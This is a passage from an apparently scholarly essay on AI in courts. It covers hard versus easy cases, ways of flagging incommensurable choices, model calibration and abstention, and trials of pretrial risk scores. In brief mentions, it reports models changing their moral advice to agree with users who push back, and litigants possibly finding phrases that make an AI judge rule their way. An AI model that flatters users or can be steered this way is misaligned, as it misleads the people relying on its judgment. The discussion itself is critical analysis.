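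A harder objection is that keeping human judges could lead to more wrong decisions. If, for example, judges got 10 cases in every 100 wrong and a machine got 4 wrong, keeping the judges would mean that 60 more people in every 1,000 received a wrong decision so that all 1,000 could have a judge who answers for the decision. Tasioulas leaves open how much answerability is worth, and for ordinary disputes about dates or sums it is probably not worth that many extra errors. In a hard case, though, there are no agreed error rates to compare. The Better Decision Argument is strongest where people can count mistakes, which is also where they least need someone to defend a contested choice.

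Answerability matters to some extent in every case, but in easy cases it may be enough that an official can reopen the file. The need for it is not an objection to decision support, as long as the person who signs has really considered the case.

### Judges who could themselves be judged

Tasioulas begins with two kinds of doctor from Plato's *Laws*. Those who treat slaves prescribe by trial and error, explain nothing and rush to the next patient. Those who treat free citizens listen, explain and prescribe nothing without consent. Tasioulas thinks a machine-learning system resembles the slaves' doctor, while a trial at its best is more like the relationship between free citizens and their doctor. Citizens use the law to guide their conduct, the judge uses the same law to assess it, and each treats the other as someone who can respond to reasons. He calls this reciprocity. It has value even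 when the ruling is mistaken, though he accepts that grossly unjust laws can destroy it.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson use a more democratic form of reciprocity to defend human judgment, even if machines become more accurate. They argue that people in a democracy govern themselves as equals, so those who judge should also be open to judgment. A juror who convicts a neighbour of dangerous driving could later be tried under the same law, which will never happen to a machine.

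In practice the roles are often not reversible. An immigration judge is very unlikely to need asylum, and few judges will face eviction. Defenders of the argument can reply that equal status is what matters, since the law would apply to the judge in the same circumstances. That is fair, but it makes the value rather abstract for the person being evicted. Juries are a better example of the ideal, but they decide few cases. According to figures Volokh cites from several American states, they decide fewer than 1 in 200 of the civil cases filed and fewer than 3 in 100 of the criminal ones.

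Volokh accepts that some people may want to keep human jurors, at least for litigants who ask for them. Reciprocity probably supports giving litigants that choice better than it supports banning machine decisions, since someone who prefers a quick, accurate machine ruling on a parking fine is not obviously less of an equal citizen.

The argument that a fellow citizen should decide is strongest when a court condemns someone's conduct, or when its choice between principles becomes law for everyone, including the judge. It has little bearing on late appeals. It rules out delegating the decision to a machine, but not using one for help, because a juror who uses a search tool is still a fellow citizen.

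### Being heard by another person

Many people feel that it would be insulting to be judged by a machine, even if it judged correctly. One defence of this feeling is that a court should recognise the person before it as a person, as well as decide the case correctly. Recognition requires some grasp of what it means to lose a child or go to prison. If machines lack this grasp, they cannot give recognition, however sympathetic their written opinions are.

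Volokh takes the feeling seriously and quotes a Soviet-era song by Yuliy Kim in honour of two lawyers who defended dissidents. The singer cannot understand how the judges fail to understand people like themselves. Volokh replies that litigants need a compassionate judgment, whether or not the judge is compassionate. If compassion matters, the panel in his test can score the opinions for it, and the machine may win. Kim's song also supports Volokh's reply, though he doesn't say so, because its judges were human and that did not help the defendants.

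Huq similarly argues that officials can process people as coldly as any computer. A quick automated decision may also show more respect for someone waiting for benefits than a sympathetic interview months later. His opponents can point to Catherine Taylor, an American who was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. Cox reports that the error was corrected only because one conscientious person checked. But her case is mostly about accuracy, and Huq would respond that the background check should be improved.

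The remaining claim is that only a human judge can recognise the person being judged, though a human judge may fail to. Tasioulas makes a similar argument about his own ideals, saying that human judging at least makes it possible to achieve them. The value of that possibility depends on how often courts realise it, and may be small in a five-minute hearing before an exhausted judge. The claim also assumes that machines lack understanding. Most people accept this about present systems, but philosophers still dispute it.

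Recognition matters most where people need to be heard, as in sentencing, custody disputes or the chemotherapy case. Few people want it from whoever checks their filing date. Unlike the argument from reciprocity, the argument from recognition also limits how AI can support a human decision. If the judge in a custody dispute reads an AI summary of what the parents said instead of listening to them, nobody has heard the parents, even though a person makes the decision.

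### One set of weights for every court

Other objections concern the legal system more than the individual. Richard Re and Alicia Solow-Niederman argued in *Developing Artificially Intelligent Justice* (2019) that AI would encourage "codified justice", which favours standardisation over discretion. As people get used to the efficiency and uniformity of AI systems, they may value those qualities more and see a judge's discretion as a defect. Tasioulas adds that lawyers who no longer decide cases may lose the skill to criticise the machine's decisions, and that the public may come to feel that law has little to do with them.

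Volokh accepts that if the public would not regard AI judges as legitimate, that may be reason enough to reject them. But he expects attitudes to change, as they did towards in vitro fertilisation. American polls found 26 percent approval of the procedure in 1969 and 60 percent in 1978.

A more serious worry is that a single system would decide every case. Suppose that 40 judges each hear 25 disputes a year about refused treatment. A judge who gives too little weight to children's wishes affects 25 families a year, but an AI system with the same fault would affect all 1,000, and there would be no other court's decisions to compare with its own. Volokh recognises a version of this problem, noting that hacking one widely used program would be far more rewarding than bribing one judge, and that litigants might discover phrases that reliably make the program rule for them. However, once somebody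 finds a fault in the system, a single correction fixes it everywhere.

He suggests using several independently designed programs, which could vote, and choosing new ones every three years. The experts who choose them could serve for eighteen years to keep the law from following every change in public mood. This arrangement would help with hacking and outdated values, but less with the law's development, which depends partly on judges disagreeing in public. After *Riggs*, for example, other courts could compare Earl's reasons with Gray's. Separate AI systems may not supply that variety. The answers of the models that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested matched one another much more often than they matched the courts' decisions.

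Volokh would also allow an all-human council, perhaps chosen for wisdom and moral character rather than legal skill, to review the most controversial decisions of an AI supreme court. This is a large concession because it means that some choices between values may belong to people, however good the machine's opinions are. But the council could review only the disputes that reached it, and if the lower courts all applied the same weights, litigants might not realise that a question was still open.

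Worries about uniformity mainly concern hard cases, since uniformity is usually a virtue in easy ones. They also apply when AI only supports decisions. If every judge consults the same recommendation system and usually agrees with it, one weighting of principles can spread through the courts even though judges still make every decision.

### Settling the objective in advance

Cox also argues from normative uncertainty against letting machines decide. The Better Decision Argument depends on designers either knowing what "better" means or being able to simply pick a definition and build it in. Cox thinks simply picking one is irrational.

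A machine that follows only the more probable of two legal theories can ignore a safe option. Suppose its designer is 51 percent sure of a theory on which a court may rule for either side, and 49 percent sure of one on which only the claimant may win. Ruling for the claimant is correct on both theories, but the machine might rule for the defendant and so run an avoidable 49 percent risk of error.

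It also ignores the stakes. The chemotherapy case illustrates this, with invented numbers. Suppose a court is 70 percent confident that it must respect the parents' refusal unless a cure is more likely than not, and 30 percent confident that it must order any treatment with a substantial chance of saving the child. The middle columns show how bad each decision would be if the view heading that column were correct, and the last column weights those losses by the court's confidence.

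| Decision | Loss if the refusal should stand (70%) | Loss if the court must protect life (30%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order treatment | 10 | 0 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Respect the refusal | 0 | 50 | 0.3 × 50 = 15 |

The court should order treatment, even though it thinks the view favouring the parents is more likely to be right. A machine built to follow the more probable view would leave the child untreated. If the chance of a cure were so small that wrongly respecting the refusal meant a loss of 10 instead of 50, the expected loss from respecting it would fall to 3, and the court should respect it. The court's decision would change because the stakes had changed, even though its confidence in each view had not. The machine would respect the refusal in both cases because it doesn't take the stakes into account.

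Cox objects to programming the machine with both views and letting it do this sum, on the grounds that nobody knows how to put the losses on a common scale. Someone who believes strongly in the parents' authority might say that forcing painful treatment on the child would be a wrong of 25, not 10. The expected loss from ordering treatment would then be 17.5, and the court should respect the refusal after all. Neither view includes a rule for converting its units into the other's, and Alexy's formula has the same weakness.

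But human judges can't convert the units either, and Cox doubts that any judge thinks in such tables. The argument is therefore against fixing an objective in advance, not against machines as such. It applies most clearly to the rule-based AI judge Cox uses as an illustration. Nobody programs a language model with a single legal theory, though training may give it leanings that work similarly. A court could test for such leanings by changing only the stakes in a case and checking whether the model's recommendation ever changes.

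Cox proposes asking how much to decide at once, and calls this the scope of choice. Drivers make some broad choices in advance, such as not to swerve for squirrels, because they have no time to think on the road. Lung allocation also suits a broad choice. Courts often have good reason to choose more narrowly, since a new case may reveal a consideration nobody had thought of.

The scope can even determine the result. Suppose a judge is torn equally between three approaches to a contract dispute. The first implies that there was a contract and the defendant broke it. The second implies that there was a contract but no breach. The third implies that the defendant's conduct would have been a breach, but there was no contract. If the judge decides issue by issue, two of the three approaches support a contract and two support a breach, so the defendant pays. If the judge decides the case as a whole,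 the defendant owes nothing under two of the three. Cox admits to having no general method for choosing the scope.

This part of Cox's argument counts against some delegation to AI in hard cases but in favour of using it for support. Engineers have begun to design systems that are uncertain about their objectives and ask people for guidance. Cox suggests that judges could use language models in a similar way, to find which of their own principles will conflict or to work out what follows from each. On this account, AI may be useful for both the moral and factual parts of a hard case, provided that it helps the judge to think and leaves the decision to the judge.

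### Who should decide a close call?

Posner, who worked with Saran to test GPT-4o and GPT-5 as judges, has said that he would want a human to "flip the coin" in close calls. This is compatible with his finding that human judges follow the law poorly. If the law supports both outcomes equally well, a machine's greater accuracy doesn't help, so a court loses little by letting a person choose.

When the law leaves a choice open, the case for having a person decide has to rest on authority and answerability. The choice becomes law for the next litigant, so someone with the authority to make law should make it and defend it. One could object that the court gives up nothing by letting a machine choose, and that a machine with fixed weights would at least treat similar litigants alike. But later courts can provide that consistency by following the choice once a person has made it.

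A literal coin would defeat the purpose. James Shull lost his judgeship for using one, and Cox's judge keeps the coin secret because no acceptable opinion could mention it. Posner's suggestion makes more sense if the person weighs the two sides and gives reasons, while knowing that another judge might reasonably have decided the other way. On this reading, people are reserved only the close calls and can use any help they like. It also depends on someone noticing that a call is close, because a system that misclassified the chemotherapy case as routine would decide it without asking a person.

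## Can hard cases be recognised before they are decided?

Leaving easy cases to machines and hard ones to people requires a sorter, which may be a person, rule or program, to separate the cases before they are decided. The sorter has to rely on the file as it arrives. Almost any sorter will classify the late appeal as easy, and this will be wrong if the file omits a letter in which the court's clerk gave a later deadline.

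### Fuller's truck

Hart assumed that his rule against vehicles in the park plainly covers a car. Fuller (1958) replied in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* with the example of local patriots who want to mount a working truck from the Second World War on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. Other residents think it an eyesore and cite the rule. The truck is a vehicle in the ordinary sense, but it will not make noise or run anyone over, so it is doubtful whether the rule should keep it out.

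Fuller argued that a rule against vehicles in a park seems easy to apply to a noisy car only because people know without thinking that the car must stay out, whether the rule is meant to protect quiet or safety. He also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. One man dozes upright at 3 a.m. while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow, but the police arrest him before he falls asleep. Only the first man slept, yet Fuller doubted that a judge who fined only the second would be unfaithful to the law. A program that just matched the facts to the law's words would treat both cases as easy and might get both wrong.

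Schauer thinks Fuller went too far. The example works only because everyone can see that a truck is a vehicle, whereas nobody would use the rule to object to a memorial bed of poppies. A legal system could also choose to follow a rule's words even when the result is silly, because it does not trust judges or police officers to make exceptions. Such a system would treat the truck as an easy case and keep it out. Hart later conceded that a legal system could instead use a rule's purpose to separate clear cases from doubtful ones.

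Whether the truck is an easy case therefore depends on how far judges may depart from the text, which is disputed. Calling a case easy often means judging that no purpose or principle is strong enough to override the plain answer. A sorter makes that judgment about every case it labels easy, usually without giving reasons.

A better definition of "hard" would not remove the problem. Schauer points out that the boundary between clear and doubtful cases is fuzzy. He illustrates the unforeseen case with the philosopher J. L. Austin's goldfinch, which passes every test for being a goldfinch and then explodes. A system that learned to sort cases from past ones would have no example like it.

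### The Identification Problem

Wang argues that AI agents have a more basic difficulty, the Identification Problem. Agents designed to find the best option cannot identify when two options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equal. The Resolution Problem is the separate difficulty of settling such a choice once an agent has recognised it. Engineers have two main ways to handle several aims at once, and Wang thinks both fail to identify hard choices.

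A weighted sum can hide a hard case. Suppose a system scores two options for a child with leukaemia from 0 to 10 on survival and comfort. Chemotherapy gets 8 and 2, and comfort care alone gets 3 and 8. With equal weights, the totals are 5.0 and 5.5, so the system recommends comfort care. With weights of 0.6 for survival and 0.4 for comfort, the totals are 5.6 and 5.0, so it recommends chemotherapy. Neither ranking shows that slightly different weights would have reversed it. If the totals were equal, the system would treat the options as equally good, which is not the same as recognising a hard choice.

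The second method finds the Pareto front, the set of options that cannot be improved on one aim without a loss on another. Chemotherapy and comfort care are both on the front, so this method leaves the choice open. But a sorter that flagged every such conflict would also send people many easy cases. Suppose another child has a dangerous but curable infection. Antibiotic injections score 9 for survival and 5 for comfort, while leaving the infection untreated scores 1 for survival and, because the injections hurt, 6 for comfort. Both options are on the front, although hardly anyone would hesitate between them. Two options that were exactly equal overall could also both be on the front.

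### Wang's ensemble and Chang's flag

Wang tentatively proposes an ensemble, a set of scoring formulas with slightly different weights. Each formula represents one permissible way to trade off the aims. If all the formulas favour the same option, the system treats the choice as easy, and if they disagree, it flags the choice as hard. The idea comes from the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz, who compare an undecided person to a divided jury. The table applies three formulas to the invented scores, with survival weighted at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 respectively.

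| Options (survival, comfort) | Totals at 0.4 | Totals at 0.5 | Totals at 0.6 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy (8, 2) or comfort care (3, 8) | 4.4 / 6.0 | 5.0 / 5.5 | 5.6 / 5.0 | Hard |
| Slightly better chemotherapy (8.2, 2) or comfort care (3, 8) | 4.5 / 6.0 | 5.1 / 5.5 | 5.7 / 5.0 | Hard |
| Much gentler chemotherapy (8, 6) or comfort care (3, 8) | 6.8 / 6.0 | 7.0 / 5.5 | 7.2 / 5.0 | Easy |
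| Antibiotics (9, 5) or no treatment (1, 6) | 6.6 / 4.0 | 7.0 / 3.5 | 7.4 / 3.0 | Easy |

The ensemble gives sensible results here. It still classifies the choice as hard after a small improvement in chemotherapy, as Chang's small-improvement test requires, but classifies it as easy after a large one.

But somebody has to decide which weights are permissible. If the designers allowed only weights from 0.4 to 0.5, every formula would favour comfort care and the system would classify the chemotherapy case as easy. The formulas also share the same list of aims. That list omits the child's own wishes, so the formulas could all give the same answer in a case that is hard because of those wishes. The system would also miss what makes Fuller's truck a hard case if nobody had listed commemoration as an aim. Wang offers the ensemble as a concept and has not tested it.

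Chang also wants machines to recognise hard choices, and to stop and wait for a person when they find one. She is leading a one-year project to build simplified versions of such a system. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, gives recruitment as an example. When two candidates are on a par, the system alerts the hiring committee, which decides what matters most for the job. The committee's answer settles the choice and changes the algorithm for later candidates. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, Chang accepts that a machine could predict what people would commit to, but thinks a prediction cannot replace the commitment.

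For public decisions, one advantage is that a single answer can guide later cases, much as a precedent does. However, an agency would have to publish each change, or applicants would not know that the criteria had shifted. Wang objects that stopping to ask a person defeats the purpose of some systems, such as self-driving cars, but courts rarely have to decide in seconds. A more serious problem for courts is that the system can flag a conflict only between values it already represents.

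Wang also doubts that language models could learn to label hard choices from data about people's decisions because, as Goodman argued, a choice does not reveal whether the person preferred the option or just picked it. Similarly, signs of a model's own uncertainty cannot distinguish incommensurable options from equal ones or from missing information. This matters less for sorting cases than for Wang's philosophical purpose. A court would want a judge to see both incommensurable and very uncertain cases, so a signal that cannot distinguish them could still be useful.

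### Asking the model how sure it is

The easiest signal to obtain is the confidence that a model states. Confidence is well calibrated if, for example, answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, most of all on hard tests, and underconfident on the easiest tests. This makes stated confidence a poor way to decide which cases to send to people, because hard cases look safer than they are and some easy ones are sent unnecessarily.

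Legal questions show a similar problem. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) asked several systems to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. Average ratings stayed between 8.8 and 9.4 even though accuracy fell on cases under modern statutes. Meta AI was wrong with a confidence of at least 9 in 31.7 percent of all cases, compared with 15 percent for Perplexity and 6.7 percent for ChatGPT.

A model's stated confidence gives some information about whether its answer is correct. In *Alvorada-Bench* (2025), which uses Brazilian university entrance exams, more than 90 percent of the answers that models gave with low uncertainty were correct, and accuracy fell steadily as stated uncertainty rose. Exam questions have agreed answers, but a hard case may not, so it is unclear what good calibration would mean there. The case would still be hard even if a model were justifiably 95 percent sure that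 a court would order the chemotherapy because the local judges always do.

### Asking again, or asking another model

Varied answers to a repeated question are a better sign of a hard case than a model's stated confidence, but still a weak one. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) had four models judge moral scenarios several times, then judge altered versions. When a model had given nearly the same verdict every time, the estimated chance that an alteration would change it was still 15 to 25 percent, so a system that accepted every consistent verdict would accept many fragile ones. When the verdicts had varied considerably, the chance was 35 to 55 percent. The correlation between variation across repeated runs and change after an alteration ranged from 0.23 for GPT-4.1 to 0.49 for DeepSeek, so repeated runs explained at most about a quarter of the variation in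 how verdicts responded to alterations.

A model's hesitation may also have little to do with the dilemma. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared models with people and concluded that some models' indecision came from randomness in their outputs, not real ambiguity. Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, came closer to hesitating on the same dilemmas as people.

Comparing different models helps less if they share a bias. The four models in the fragility study agreed on about 71 percent of scenarios. But in the medical ethics cases of Mitsuyama and colleagues, models agreed slightly more often on the hard cases than on the easy ones. Agreement between models is therefore poor evidence that a case is easy, though there is still good reason to involve a person when they disagree.

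Researchers also lack an answer key for testing a sorter. For *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026), three people chose the better action in each of 100 dilemmas. Any two of them agreed only 65 to 69 percent of the time, about a third of the way from chance to complete agreement. They agreed almost completely on what would be best for the person described, so the difficulty was in deciding what was right overall. Researchers could treat the dilemmas that divided people as the hard ones, but they would need several people to judge every training case, and three people who happened to think alike could still miss a conflict.

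Models may also miss conflicts that people notice. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) compared how models and people chose between patients who needed a transplant, and found that models expressed indecision far less often. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) found that models' explanations drew on a narrower range of values than people's, regardless of how much people agreed about the dilemma. This seems to conflict with Zhu and Lazar's finding that leading models can list most of the relevant considerations, but the difference may be that Zhu and Lazar asked for a list. A sorter should probably also ask for a list of considerations against the obvious answer before asking whether the case is easy.

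### Letting the model decline

A model could also decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. Demir tested this in *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) with 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cited an earlier case, and the model had to choose which of several holdings (statements of what a court decided) the citation referred to. In 1,670 passages, Demir replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, so the right answer was "none of these".

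Six language models, with little or no extended reasoning, still picked a holding in 38 to 86 percent of those passages. Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious of them, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30 percent of the passages without a correct one, but also declined to answer in 26 percent of the passages that had one.

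Requiring two models to agree worked better. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash alone chose a wrong holding in 18.4 percent of a test sample and sent 3.0 percent to a person unnecessarily. When Demir accepted its answer only if a decision model gave the same one, wrong choices fell to 9.4 percent and unnecessary reviews rose to 12.7 percent. If a wrong citation costs $k$ times as much as an unnecessary review, the combination is cheaper when

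$$9.4k + 12.7 < 18.4k + 3.0$$

This holds when $k$ is above about 1.08. The extra reviews would almost certainly be worthwhile in a court, where a false citation can mislead a judge.

A missing holding is a much simpler problem than a conflict of principles. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) notes that large models also tend to answer wrongly instead of abstaining when they lack information they need. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) comes closer to hard cases because it let models answer that the evidence conflicted, though they often chose a side anyway. It also criticises systems that have only one way to decline, because insufficient and conflicting evidence are different problems. The same distinction matters in court, where a missing postmark calls for more investigation but somebody with authority has to weigh conflicting principles.

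### A late claim that was not routine

Saka (2026), in *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, tested a program on 1,000 cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The program predicted whether the Court had found a violation, decided the case if its confidence passed a threshold, and otherwise referred it to a person. It decided 14 percent of the cases, 96.8 percent of them correctly. It referred 96.3 percent of the cases it would have got wrong.

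These figures, from an author at a legal AI company, are less impressive than they look. The Court had found a violation in about 90 percent of the cases, so a program that always predicted a violation would have been right about as often. The test on all 1,000 cases used word statistics, not a language model. For the rarer cases without a violation, the program's error rate exceeded the promised limit in 46 percent of repeated trials. A sorter can therefore have a good overall record but be unreliable for people whose cases end differently from most.

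One of Saka's examples resembles the late appeal. An elderly man had a child with a married woman and kept in regular contact until she tried to take the child abroad. He then asked the national courts to recognise him as the father. They rejected his claim as too late, without considering the reasons for his delay or the child's interests, and the European Court found a violation.

Claude Opus 4.8 put the chance of a violation at 70 percent and gave its highest scores to the paragraphs about what the courts had refused to consider. That estimate is uncertain enough to justify sending the case to a person. But one formula for combining its paragraph scores gave a chance of only 12 percent, which would have made the case look safe to reject. The file also described the conflict because the man had already complained about it, whereas a clerk who received the original claim may have seen little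 more than a missed deadline.

### Two ways to sort wrongly

A sorter can err by sending an easy case to a person or by missing a hard one. Suppose an agency handles 100,000 cases a year, of which 2,000 are hard. The table compares three imaginary sorters.

| Sorter | Hard cases missed | Easy cases sent to a person | Cases sorted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nothing | 2,000 | 0 | 98% |
| Misses 5% of hard cases, flags 10% of easy ones | 100 | 9,800 | 90% |
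| Misses 1% of hard cases, flags 30% of easy ones | 20 | 29,400 | 71% |

The useless sorter has the best overall accuracy, so an agency should ask a supplier for the two error rates separately. Even the second sorter, which catches 95 percent of hard cases, misses 500 in five years. Moving to the third prevents 80 misses a year but requires 19,600 more reviews, or 245 for each extra hard case found. At twenty minutes per review, finding each extra hard case takes about 82 hours. This seems worthwhile for refused medical treatment but excessive for parking fines.

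Saka's rule for setting the threshold is to automate a case only if the chance of error is no greater than the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error. If a review costs $50 and an error costs $5,000, the chance of error must be at most 1 percent. The rule works for disputed dates or sums. It is much harder to apply to a hard case, where people may not agree on what an error is. When a hard case is missed, the outcome may be the same one a judge might have reached, but the person affected has still lost the chance to have somebody consider the competing principle and give reasons.

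Missed cases are also likely to be alike. For example, a sorter that never receives letters from court staff will miss every appeal that depends on one. Unnecessary referrals cause delay and can introduce mistakes, since even under Wyoming's simple rule, 3 of 13 judges reached an unexpected answer. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that women and people from racialised communities may be referred more often because training data represent them poorly. Whether this helps or harms them depends on how well the judge decides without the model. As *READY or Not* (2026) points out, the share of cases a system refers does not show what happens to them afterwards.

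### Who can find a missed case?

The system that missed a hard case usually cannot find it, because whatever made the case hard may not be in its data. The people affected can often identify it because they know the missing facts. The appellant who filed late knows about the clerk's letter, and the child's parents know what the first course of chemotherapy was like. They can raise these facts only if they learn that a machine decided the case, receive its reasons and have an affordable way to object.

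Appeals are a useful sign of hard cases, especially when several successful ones concern the same rule, but they are a skewed sample. Schauer cites the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn's remark that litigated cases are to the mass of disputes what sleeping sickness is to normal life. People are more likely to appeal when they have money, a lawyer or a great deal to lose, so a low appeal rate does not show that the remaining cases were easy. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, the daughters lost in the lower courts, and the principle prevailed only because they appealed.

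Random audits can reach people who never complain. Reviewers would take a random sample of the cases that the sorter had cleared and decide whether each was easy, without seeing the sorter's reasons beforehand. The samples have to be large. The second sorter in the table clears 88,300 cases a year, including the 100 hard ones it misses. An audit of 1,000 cleared cases would have about a one in three chance of finding none of the missed ones, and the agency would need to check about 2,650 to have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. Two reviewers should read each file separately, because a disagreement between them is a sign that the case was not easy.

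Even careful auditors cannot notice a letter that nobody put in the file, so some auditors would have to contact the people concerned. Asking before the decision takes less work. A court could send every late appellant a short notice asking whether there is any reason the deadline should not apply, and refer the case to a judge if the answer raises one. The notice would give the appellant with the clerk's letter a reason to send it in.

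## What does AI advice do to the person who still has to decide?

A court that refers its hard cases to a judge keeps a person in charge of them, but the judge may not weigh the considerations independently if they read an AI system's output first. The output may correct the judge's view of the facts, as it is usually meant to, but it may also change how much weight the judge gives each consideration, possibly without anyone noticing.

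### Scores that change the weights

Courts have used pretrial risk scores for much longer than they have used language models. A score estimates how likely an arrested person is to miss a court date or commit a crime if released before trial. The judge must also consider the person's liberty, so the score covers only one of the factors in the decision.

Supporters of these scores assume that the scores improve the judge's estimate of risk without affecting the rest of the decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) tested this assumption on 2,140 people recruited online in the United States. Participants read the same profiles of defendants, but some decided whether to detain them and others only estimated the risk. In each group, only some people saw a risk score. This let Green and Chen compare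 decisions made with and without the score about defendants who seemed equally risky.

The score made the estimates more accurate, but it also changed how people used them. If $p$ is the probability that a participant detains a defendant and $r$ is the perceived risk in tens of percentage points, the fitted model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \begin{cases} -2.74 + 0.60\,r & \text{without the score} \\ -3.88 + 0.87\,r & \text{with the score} \end{cases}$$

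When the perceived risk was 30 percent, seeing the score lowered the chance of detention from about 28 percent to 22 percent. When the perceived risk was 60 percent, seeing the score raised the chance from about 70 percent to 79 percent. Perceived risk therefore had more influence on the decision when people saw the score.

In simulations, this change in weighting reduced detention by 4.9 percentage points for white defendants and 3.0 points for Black defendants, which widened the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points. Nobody had chosen that result, although one could defend it because detention fell for both groups.

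A second part of the experiment concerned government loans for home improvements. Seeing the score lowered participants' average estimate of risk from 38.5 to 24.3 percent. According to the simulations, this change alone would have reduced rejections from about 22 to 15 percent. But participants who saw the score rejected 23 percent of applicants, because it also made them more cautious at every level of risk. For an applicant with a perceived risk of 30 percent, the chance of rejection rose from 8.7 to 18.8 percent.

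Participants did not seem to realise this. Those who had seen a score gave risk more weight, yet they expressed less support for basing decisions on risk. A court could not rule out this effect by asking judges whether a score had influenced them.

These participants were lay people with nothing at stake, and Green and Chen had to infer how risky they thought a defendant was from other participants' estimates. Green and Chen also describe an earlier experiment in which 340 judges sentenced imaginary defendants. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a poor defendant and less likely to imprison a better-off one. Scores can therefore influence judges too, though that experiment could not show whether the judges changed how much weight they gave to risk or only their estimates of it.

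### A randomised trial at bail hearings

The best evidence from real hearings comes from Dane County, Wisconsin. From 2017 to 2019, researchers randomly provided or withheld the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on a person's age, charge and criminal history. A second formula turned the score into a recommendation. The judicial officer, called a commissioner, could require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which involves no deposit.

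*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows how often the commissioner required cash.

| Recommendation | Cash required, score withheld | Cash required, score provided |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (15%) | 70 of 613 (11%) |
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43%) | 173 of 335 (52%) |
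| All cases | 238 of 943 (25%) | 243 of 948 (26%) |

The score raised agreement with the recommendations from 69.9 percent to 75.5 percent. It changed which people had to pay but hardly changed how many. The decisions did not become more accurate, judged by whether people missed court or committed crimes. Following every recommendation would have made the decisions worse, because the formula recommended requiring cash from more people who would have caused no trouble. Llama 3, an old language model given the same information, was also harsher than the commissioners.

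*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reported similar final results. Among people who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of new crime, 45 percent received a signature bond when the commissioner saw the score, compared with 58 percent when the commissioner did not. Across all cases, 28 percent of people later committed a new crime when the commissioner had the score and 27 percent when the commissioner did not, a difference that chance could easily explain. Time spent in jail before trial did not change either.

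Griffin and colleagues suspect that the score predicted behaviour poorly and that bail made little difference. They estimate that only about 5 percent of people would behave differently because of the type of bail. They conclude that the score did no harm. That seems slightly generous, since some people had to find money they would not otherwise have needed, with no measurable benefit to anyone.

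An effect that is small on average can also be large in close cases. At one Dane County hearing covered by PBS Wisconsin, the prosecution wanted $300 in cash from a man with three pending cases, and the defence wanted a signature bond. "I think it's a close call," the decision-maker said, and followed the score. If one case in five were that close and the score mattered only in those, a rise of 5.6 points in overall agreement would mean that the score changed the decision in more than a quarter of the close cases.

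Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated that commissioners should see the score only in extreme cases, where a person had many risk factors. Even then, the error rate would fall by only about one percentage point. If that is right, the score is least useful in close cases, where a commissioner may most want help.

### Judges who override the score

In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on risk scores. They found that the scores had modest effects at most and that judges often overrode them, with no sign that judges relied on them too much. In one study of sentencing in Virginia, the scores' influence declined over time.

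This is reassuring about risk scores but weak evidence about language models. Most risk scores are simple formulas that predict only moderately well. One review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for pretrial scores, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Judges may find it much easier to ignore a risk score than a fluent opinion that discusses the case they are deciding.

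A judge who overrides a score may know something the formula leaves out, such as an aggravating detail in the police report, or may be reacting to something irrelevant. In a study discussed by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Angelova and colleagues examined 62 judges and found that some did better than the score, apparently because they picked out useful details. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which predicted little. In the Virginia study, judges who departed from the recommendation tended to give longer sentences to Black defendants.

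Judges can also use a score to defend a decision they wanted to make anyway. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), a study of criminal courts, found that judges selectively cited risk scores to justify punitive decisions in pretrial hearings. In such cases the judge still does the weighing, but the reasons given in court are misleading, because the judge would have ignored a score that supported the opposite decision.

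### Moral advice that people think they ignored

A language model can advise on the whole decision, including the part a risk score leaves to the judge. In 2023 Sebastian Krügel, Andreas Ostermaier and Matthias Uhl asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and got arguments both for and against. They then showed each of 767 Americans one of these answers and asked them to judge a trolley dilemma. People who read an argument for the sacrifice were more likely to accept it, even when they knew a chatbot had written the argument. Yet 80 percent said the advice had not influenced them.

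In a follow-up experiment, released in 2025, the same researchers found that people followed advice as readily without reasons as with them. The same was true when the advice supposedly came from a human moral adviser. The researchers suggest that advice of any kind gives people an easy way out of a dilemma. If so, requiring a model to explain its advice would do little to make people judge it critically.

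A judge who spends weeks on a case would probably be less swayed by AI advice than someone answering a survey about a runaway trolley. However, some models' moral advice depends on how the question is worded. One judge might ask whether to authorise the child's chemotherapy and another whether to refuse it, and each might receive a convincing answer that contradicts the other's. Some models also change their advice to agree with a user who argues back.

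### Deference, anchors and lost skills

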